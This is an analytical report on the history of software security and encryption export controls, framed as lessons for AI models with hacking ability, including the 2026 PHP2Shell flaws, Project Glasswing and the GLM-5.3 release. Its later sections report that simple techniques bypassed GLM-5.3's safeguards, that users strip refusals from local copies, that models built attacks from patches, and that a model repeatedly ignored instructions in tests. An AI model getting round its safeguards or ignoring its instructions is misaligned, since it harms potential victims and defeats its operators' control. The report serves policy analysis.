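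Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004, turned on XP's built-in firewall by default. Most people had never turned it on themselves. The firewall blocks unsolicited incoming connections, so a worm like Blaster cannot reach the flawed program even if the owner has not patched it. The update also pressed users to let Windows install future patches automatically.

Other changes made flaws harder to exploit. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all sent a program more data than it had set aside room for. The surplus overwrote neighbouring memory and caused the computer to run the attacker's instructions. Service Pack 2 introduced data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running instructions from memory meant for data. Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, began loading parts of the system at random addresses, so attackers could not easily predict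 where to find them.

Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report for the first half of 2013 gives, for different versions of Windows, the share of computers on which Microsoft's security software encountered malicious programs and the number on which its removal tool found an infection.

| Windows version | First sold | Encountered malicious software | Infected, per 1,000 computers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
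| XP | 2001 | 16.3% | 9.1 |
| Vista | 2007 | 16.5% | 5.5 |
| Windows 7 | 2009 | 19.1% | 4.9 |
| Windows 8 | 2012 | 12.4% | 1.6 |

Windows 7 computers encountered malicious software more often than XP computers but had only about half as many infections, which suggests that the newer design helped. The figures do not show how much any one protection contributed. Windows 8 came with antivirus software already running, and people who kept a twelve-year-old system probably differed from those who bought a new one. The table also does not show what the firewall achieved, because the XP machines in it had Service Pack 3, which included the firewall.

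All of this depended on Microsoft's dominance. Windows ran on more than 90% of desktop computers, so Microsoft could change the defaults on hundreds of millions of machines, much as the Bank of Canada could redesign every Canadian banknote. That dominance had also made the worms so destructive, since a single flaw in Windows exposed most of the world's PCs.

Service Pack 2 stopped some businesses' programs from working, and Microsoft gave businesses a tool that blocked its automatic installation for 240 days. Automatic updating also created a new way for one mistake to spread. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours.

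### What the worm years cost

The research firm Computer Economics estimated that malicious software caused $17.1 billion in damage worldwide in 2000, $17.5 billion in 2004, and almost $100 billion in total from 2000 to 2006. These figures are rough extrapolations from surveys and include staff time and lost business as well as repairs.

Its estimate for 2006 was still $13.3 billion, although outbreaks like Slammer had become rare. Attackers had moved from worms that everyone noticed to quieter programs that stole passwords or sent spam. Many of these arrived through email attachments or web pages, and a firewall does not stop a program that the user chooses to run. The Storm botnet spread this way in 2007 and 2008. But worms could still spread widely. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, a month after Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the flaw it used.

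### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites, and no company controls it as Microsoft controls Windows. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment left half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. In the other, an error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

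A developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). At the time, nobody knew a practical way to attack it. Every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

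AI-assisted research ended the uncertainty on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported attacks based on the flaw. The repair became the foundation's top priority but took 71 days. The foundation uses AI to check and group incoming reports, but people make every decision and work on every patch. They also had to deal with more than 100 reports after 1 July that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

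Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the developers planned to get the patch to the largest hosting companies before announcing it. But news of the flaws began circulating online on 20 October, about 23 hours before the public release. In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon's security team said it found the first demonstration attack code about 11 hours after the leak and saw several apparently separate groups trying attacks before the patch came out. It had also recorded an attempt on 17 October, so someone may have known about the flaws before the leak.

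CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes a filtering rule that the company released almost four hours before the patch. The rule blocks incoming requests that resemble the attack, so it can protect unpatched servers. By 25 October CrowdSec had seen such requests from 1,187 internet addresses. Half of these addresses had sent only one request, although the known attack methods needed several requests to the same server.

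On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

Evidence of real break-ins followed three days later. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, the devices that guard an organisation's connection to the internet. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese attacker who had identified about 19,000 firewalls online, narrowed these to 240 in selected countries with suitable software, and written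 an attack specifically for them. The attacker went further with two of the 24, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

Dream also found signs that the attacker had used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool. DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight models, but their makers also offer them as online services, so their use does not show that the attacker needed downloadable weights.

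These attacks were targeted and did not spread widely as Slammer did. Whittaker credits both the coordinated release and luck. Luck probably mattered more, because many servers remained unpatched and attackers still could not break into them on a large scale. An attack worked only if the server's memory was in the right state, which is hard to achieve when many visitors are using the server. The security company Sansec, quoted by CrowdSec, found that the publicly circulating attack code did not work on a default PHP installation. The security firm Trail of Bits had a much better, unreleased version, which its head said worked on ordinary servers under load. If that version had leaked on 20 October, server owners might have had hours to patch instead of weeks.

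Attackers' interest in a flaw can grow quickly when attack code works. CrowdSec found that the number of IP addresses attacking React2Shell, an earlier flaw in web software, rose 27-fold between the second and sixth days.

The October patches did not fix everything. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Around the same time, a fix was about to appear for another flaw that had been public since two days after the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Four days later Arghire reported another way to break in (2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). An owner who patched promptly in October therefore had to patch again in November.

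The alarm also caused disruption. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and administrators everywhere dropped other work. On 3 December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". The small number of known victims is consistent with both, since the danger may never have been great or administrators may have patched in time.

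### Systems that are slow to patch

DreamHost, a hosting company, said on its status page that it had applied the PHP patches across its entire network. Its customers did not have to do anything. People who run their own servers have to install the patch and then restart PHP, because copies of PHP already running keep the flaw until they stop.

Some server owners had no official patch to install. PHP's developers fixed only versions 8.2 and later, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official release for 8.1 and older. Owners of those servers must move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of a website. Windows XP users were in a similar position until Microsoft issued a patch during the WannaCry attack of 2017, three years after it had ended support.

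PHP also runs inside equipment whose owners may not know it. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, mentions twelve-year-old home routers, network storage and office appliances. Their owners depend on the manufacturer for a patch, and the manufacturer may have stopped making them. Sanabria considers them a low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them. Firewalls are more exposed because they connect directly to the internet, and the attacker in Dream's report chose them.

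The Mirai worm had already shown that malware can spread widely when most of the machines can't be updated. In 2016 it infected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory-set passwords, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 of them. Many had no automatic updates, and their owners had no reason to notice the infection because the devices still worked.

Hospitals, factories and power plants may need a manufacturer's approval before changing a machine's software, and they cannot always turn the machine off. In January 2003 Slammer entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down. The plant's staff had not installed Microsoft's patch and did not know that it existed.

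In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing to reach hospitals and other poorly defended organisations as well as technology companies. These organisations would then find their flaws sooner, but they would still need staff and spare equipment to fix them. If they patch after an attack, they also have to remove whatever the attacker installed. On 22 of the 24 firewalls that Dream found, the attacker had only installed a hidden way back in, which patching PHP does not remove.

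## Hacking tools released to the public to force better security

By the early 1990s some security researchers had concluded that private warnings rarely persuaded software makers to fix flaws or computer owners to install the fixes. They began publishing tools that anyone could use to find a weakness or demonstrate an attack. They knew that criminals would download the tools too, but expected the pressure on defenders to make computers safer overall. Supporters of open AI models similarly expect the benefits of public release to outweigh the harm from misuse.

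### SATAN

In the 1993 paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology advised administrators to test their networks as an intruder would. They then wrote a program to do this, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. It scanned a computer or a whole network and listed the known weaknesses it found, with an explanation of how to fix each one.

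The plan to give SATAN to everyone caused alarm. An industry newspaper compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", according to Brown's *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (1995). The security expert Donn Parker feared the internet would be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy", as Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* recounts. Farmer had moved to Silicon Graphics, which wanted to sell the program, limit it to customers or stop the release. He refused and left the company, according to Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014).

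Skilled attackers learned little from SATAN. Brown reported that all the flaws it looked for were already public, although they were hard to find and collect. Fisher (1995), in *A Look at SATAN*, a bulletin from the US Energy Department's computer response team, noted that a free scanner called ISS had existed for several years. But SATAN was more powerful than ISS and let people point and click in a web browser. It therefore made the most difference to people who could not have assembled the knowledge themselves.

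Farmer and Venema also released SATAN in stages. Under the schedule in *Satan-where to find it*, selected experts got a copy on 24 February 1995, larger sites got a test version on 15 March, when the documentation became public, and everyone else got the program on 5 April. Defenders used the 40 days before the full release to prepare. CERT's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), published two days before that release, was based on a test copy and listed free tools that administrators could run immediately. By 7 April the Energy Department's team had written Courtney, a program that detected SATAN's scans.

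People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. A month after the release, Parker conceded that the predicted disaster had not yet happened. SATAN itself had a flaw that could reveal a password, and CERT's *REVISED SATAN Vulnerability* warned that altered copies were circulating.

Farmer later measured how much the release had achieved by surveying about 2,200 computers in November and December 1996 for *Shall We Dust Moscow?*. Of the 1,734 that hosted websites for banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations, 65% appeared to have a significant weakness, and 31% were open to anyone who typed a few commands, according to the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. The figures for 469 randomly chosen computers were 33% and 17%.

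Nobody had done a comparable survey before SATAN, so security may have improved from an even lower level. Still, nearly a third of the prominent sites were wide open after the program had been freely available for 20 months. Farmer blamed organisations for running too many services on one machine, and said that security advice rarely reached non-specialists. The harm may have stayed low mainly because there was little to steal. Garfinkel (1996) noted in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that none of the vulnerable sites held truly sensitive information such as bank statements.

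### Metasploit and fuzzers

SATAN reported weaknesses, but Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in October 2003, could exploit them. It collects attack code for known flaws in a common format, so a user can choose which flaw to exploit and what to do on the target machine. Professional testers use it to check that a patch works or convince a sceptical manager that a flaw matters.

Judging by the dates, Metasploit contributed little to the largest security improvements of that period. Microsoft had begun its security drive in January 2002, and worms such as Blaster were reason enough for it to turn on the Windows firewall in 2004. Metasploit became a standard tool for testing, but attackers adopted it too. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that criminals and spies used to control hacked computers, and about a tenth of them ran Metasploit.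 This does not show how many of those attackers would have succeeded without it.

Fuzzers, the automated bug-finders that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, date back to at least 1988, when Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin had students feed random characters to the standard programs on Unix computers. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze. The group published its results in 1990 and made its tools available to everyone. When it repeated the test in 1995, 15% to 43% of the programs on commercial versions of Unix still failed, and many of the bugs reported in 1990 remained. The manufacturers had the tools and full access to their own code, but had made little use of either.

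A better free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, appeared in November 2013. It tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and builds on the inputs that reach new parts. Five months later, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the web's secure servers. The journalist Hanno Böck later showed that American Fuzzy Lop could find Heartbleed in about six hours.

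In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source programs at the company's expense. By 2025 it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws in about 1,000 projects.

This record supports the claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay that such tools ended up helping defence. But equal tools and better access to the code may not have been enough. Defenders had both in 1990, and the large gains came only after companies paid to run the tools constantly and maintainers were ready to act on the results. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that most of the funding for these tools came from people and organisations working on cyber defence.

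### Firesheep

On 24 October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser. Many websites at the time encrypted a user's password but not the pages that followed. Each page request carried a cookie, a small file that identified the logged-in user, and anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy it. Firesheep displayed the exposed accounts of people nearby and let the user open one by double-clicking it. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day.

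Specialists had known about this weakness for years, and a researcher had demonstrated a similar tool in 2007. The table shows when four large services offered encryption for the whole visit and when they made it standard for all users.

| Service | Offered as an option | Standard for all users |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | July 2013 |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |
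| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 |

Gmail's change cannot have been a response to Firesheep. Facebook and Twitter acted within five months of Firesheep's release, which probably hurried them. But Facebook said just after the release that it was already testing encryption, and in the following weeks it also had to deal with the theft of users' passwords across Tunisia. Yahoo waited more than two years to offer encryption as an option, and made it standard only after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013.

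Smaller websites needed a cheaper and simpler way to encrypt. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, provided one when it began issuing free certificates to the public in December 2015. According to its figures, the share of page loads that used encryption rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. So Firesheep put pressure on a few famous companies that could each protect hundreds of millions of users with one change, but much of the web adopted encryption later and for other reasons.

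### Disclosure deadlines

Security researchers had to decide when to publish flaws as well as tools. Subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, often posted full details immediately because software makers had ignored private reports. The makers wanted researchers to keep flaws secret until a patch was ready, but secrecy gave the makers no reason to hurry.

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when it expires, even if there is no patch. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, has used 90 days since 2014. If the maker meets the deadline, the team now normally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it.

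Publishing flaws speeds up patches. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 study that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. In 2021, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

Publication also helps attackers by letting many more of them exploit a flaw. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș examined records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

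In a 2015 study, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws that researchers published immediately with flaws they first reported through restricted channels. They found that immediate publication did not change the total volume of attacks, but attacks came sooner and reached more organisations. The effect was stronger in periods with many new flaws, when security staff were busiest. This is worrying because AI can find many flaws at once.

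Together, these studies support warning a product's maker privately about a flaw and then setting a firm deadline. This works because the flaw is in a particular product and its maker can fix it. A developer about to publish a powerful model has no single company to warn, since the model may find flaws in almost any software.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a similar head start with an AI model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to vetted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including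 271 in an early build of Firefox and a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

OpenAI started a $1 million grant programme for defenders in 2023, and in February 2026 it promised them another $10 million in credits for its models. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient.

The Firefox results test their argument that language models merely extend tools already far beyond human ability. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had used fuzzers for years, yet many of the newly found flaws were ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes such flaws as notoriously hard to find by fuzzing and says that AI covers this area much more thoroughly. The models therefore added a great deal to the older tools, and in this case defenders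 had the models first.

Anyone can read Firefox's source code, so better access to it matters less here. Mozilla's main advantages are that it knows the program well and can send a fix to every user. Even secret code may offer less protection than it used to. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested whether models could work backwards from a published patch to an attack on computers that had not yet installed it. Mythos built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The two tasks were different, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the model could build attacks without the source code.

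This makes slow patching more dangerous. Suppose an attacker used to need 21 days to turn a patch into an attack, and now needs one. A company that installs patches after two days goes from no exposure to one day, and a hospital that takes 30 days goes from nine days to 29. Every public fix by Glasswing's members could create this kind of exposure for anyone who is slow to update. But as Anthropic notes, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

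### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The head start lasted less than five months before a comparable open model appeared. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on another test where a leading closed model scored 78.0% (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026)).

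*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights and first gave the model to selected security partners for two weeks of testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay on safety grounds. Two weeks is much shorter than the 45 or 90 days a software maker normally gets to fix a single flaw.

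Anthropic responded in September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The paper concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

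People who run the model themselves can remove its refusals, so the bypass rate hardly matters for them. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) describes an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-flash whose makers say it refuses nothing in a standard test of harmful requests. It runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. jyn still expects that defenders can fix most of the dangerous flaws if they use the best models quickly.

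*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, defends open models by arguing that Glasswing controlled one model but not the capability. It says that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had obtained comparable results by running older open models in parallel. But the firms searched programs in which Mythos had already found flaws. That is easier than searching without knowing whether any exist, so the results only partly undermine the case for restricted access.

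R Street also objects that restrictions can take tools away from defenders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. A government or company can't withdraw an open model from the people defending a hospital's network.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's questions about the incident triggered the security filters of closed models, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Clem Delangue, the company's head, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called this overstated (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the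 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The episode shows that filters on closed models can obstruct honest defenders. Giving verified defenders unfiltered access would also solve this problem, provided that the model's provider could approve them in time.

GLM-5.3 has also found flaws for defenders to fix. Z.ai said the model had discovered 2,436 of them in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). The company launched a scanning service that uses the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) points out that this could make such checks cheaper for companies.

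The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further, writing in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become open in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. A run of critical flaws followed, including the flaws in PHP, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the prediction but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Lambert still expects an acceleration of familiar problems rather than a collapse.

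A quiet month was weak evidence in any case, because the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitraș studied went unnoticed for about ten months on average. October's flaws are not conclusive either, since OpenAI and others had found the PHP flaws with closed models and reported them so that developers could fix them. Lambert also cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited it. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to attract victims to the page.

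### Proofs that a flaw is absent

Searching for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but proving that software lacks a certain kind of flaw mostly helps defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude worked with the company Theorem and sometimes had to fix a bug before writing a proof. Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

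Each proof covers only the property it states. One shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not rule out attacks that use a stolen password or a badly chosen setting. But even a better model cannot help an attacker find a flaw that has been proved absent, so proofs could shift the balance towards defenders more lastingly than another round of bug-hunting. The work supports the case for open release less well, because Anthropic did it with its own closed model.

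### Tools that carry out the attack

SATAN looked for a short list of known weaknesses. Once an administrator had fixed them all, it could find nothing more unless somebody added new checks. A general AI model can search beyond any fixed list for unknown flaws, write the attack and adapt when the first attempt fails.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. A human attacker would still have plenty to do, but someone who can run many copies of the model does not need each one to succeed.

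The same ability helps defenders, because a model can write patches as well as attacks. Pessimists Archive regrets that SATAN, unlike Mythos, could not repair the flaws it found. But as the PHP flaws showed, writing the patch is often not the slowest part of fixing a flaw.

### Organisations without security staff

Fisher wrote in 1995 that the safety of any system depended "on who utilizes SATAN first". A large software company can expect to find flaws before attackers do, because it can run an AI model on new code before releasing it. Schools, hospitals and water utilities mostly can't expect to do the same. They benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a product they use and the update installs automatically. But those updates don't fix programs a contractor wrote years ago, equipment that is no longer supported, or poor security settings.

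Many weaknesses in water systems are not hard to find. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply with legal requirements for security planning. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. A free AI model could identify such weaknesses, but an employee would still need to read its report and have the time and authority to act on it.

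Kapoor and Narayanan want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products, which would bring outside experts to these organisations. Those experts would mostly find more flaws to fix. In 1996 Farmer wrote that most organisations could not monitor their own critical systems effectively, and suggested that an outside firm or consultant monitor and patch them. He thought the only lasting solution was probably for manufacturers to sell products that were secure from the start, but that this would be the hardest to achieve.

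## Consumer encryption: failed controls and changed police methods

No government stopped people from downloading SATAN or Metasploit, but from the 1970s until 2000 the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government feared that hostile governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their messages. Encryption spread anyway, and criminals do use it. The government gave up most of its restrictions, and police and intelligence services had to find other ways to get information.

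### Public keys and key length

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key in private. Public-key encryption removed this step. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the user keeps secret. In the RSA system, invented at MIT in 1977, a very small public key might consist of the numbers 3 and 33. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient's private key is 7. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the private key, so real keys use the product of two prime numbers that are each hundreds of digits long. No publicly known method can find those primes from their product in a practical amount of time.

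Because RSA is slow, a web browser typically used it only to agree on a temporary secret key, which encrypted everything else. An eavesdropper could still try every possible secret key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long a search at that speed would take.

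| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

### Encryption as a munition

Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used encryption. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reacted when academics began to publish on the subject. The agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. An engineers' association then received a warning that its symposium on cryptography would break the arms export rules. Newspapers reported this as harassment, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to universities instead, and they accepted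 a limited national security review of their work.

The US government classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. As a general policy, the department approved commercial products with 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It also let some products with 56-bit keys go to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. An "export" could take place inside the United States, so someone might need a licence to discuss advanced cryptography at a conference with foreigners in the audience.

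Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, tested these rules in 1991 by giving away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with long keys. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached Europe. Federal investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann in 1993 and closed it in January 1996 without bringing charges.

The rules were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook containing the code for several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters used this distinction by printing the program's source code in books, shipping the books to Europe, and scanning the pages back into a computer.

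### Clipper, Bernstein and the retreat

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in which manufacturers would put a government-designed chip called Clipper into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a second key, unique to the chip, that could unlock the calls, and police with a court order could obtain both halves. This arrangement is called key escrow.

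Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the Clipper chip's key escrow in 1994. Each encrypted conversation began with a block of data that let the police identify the chip and recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze generated random blocks until one passed the check. The two sides could then use Clipper's strong encryption while the police received a useless block. Few people bought Clipper telephones anyway, since buyers could choose products without escrow.

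Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent study, which the National Research Council published in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Thirteen of the study committee's 16 members had clearance to see classified material. The committee expected criminals to use encryption and some investigations to suffer badly. It still concluded that wide civilian use was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm, because encryption also prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets. It opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and considered it too early for the government to promote key escrow aggressively.

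The committee recommended relaxing export controls step by step, starting by allowing 56-bit exports, rather than ending them. This would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. The committee also gave high priority to developing new technical capabilities for police and intelligence services, and expected these to yield more information than promoting escrow would. It noted that the police had coped with new technology quite well for 50 years. This was an early official plan for adapting to encryption, using export controls to slow its spread while funding preparations for it.

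Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, also challenged the controls in court. He had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. A district court agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it did. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore put pressure on the government without setting a final precedent. The Congressional Research Service reports that other federal courts had rejected similar claims.

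By then the government was already relaxing its export controls. In 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a key-recovery system within two years. It dropped that condition in 1998. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and could refuse sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

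### Encryption products from other countries

American export rules could not stop a German or Swiss company from writing its own software. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found 17 months earlier. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used ciphers with keys longer than the 56-bit American standard. Some foreign sellers told customers that American products meant red tape and weak encryption.

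German banks, for example, wanted to offer online banking but could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so the German company Brokat supplied it. A US government advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, reported that within about four years Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. A count of products also doesn't show how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. A bank or a drug trafficker could find a strong foreign product in 1999, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The National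 Research Council had similarly judged that export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 count when American officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, so an American law requiring access for the police would leave determined criminals with hundreds of alternatives. The foreign total is lower than in 1999, but the two teams collected their data differently, so the difference does not show a decline.

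### The flaws that export rules left behind

The browsers that American companies sold abroad could use only weak keys, so websites had to support weak keys too. The standard for secure web connections therefore included "export-grade" options. Many servers still had these options switched on in 2015, fifteen years after a change in the rules had made them unnecessary.

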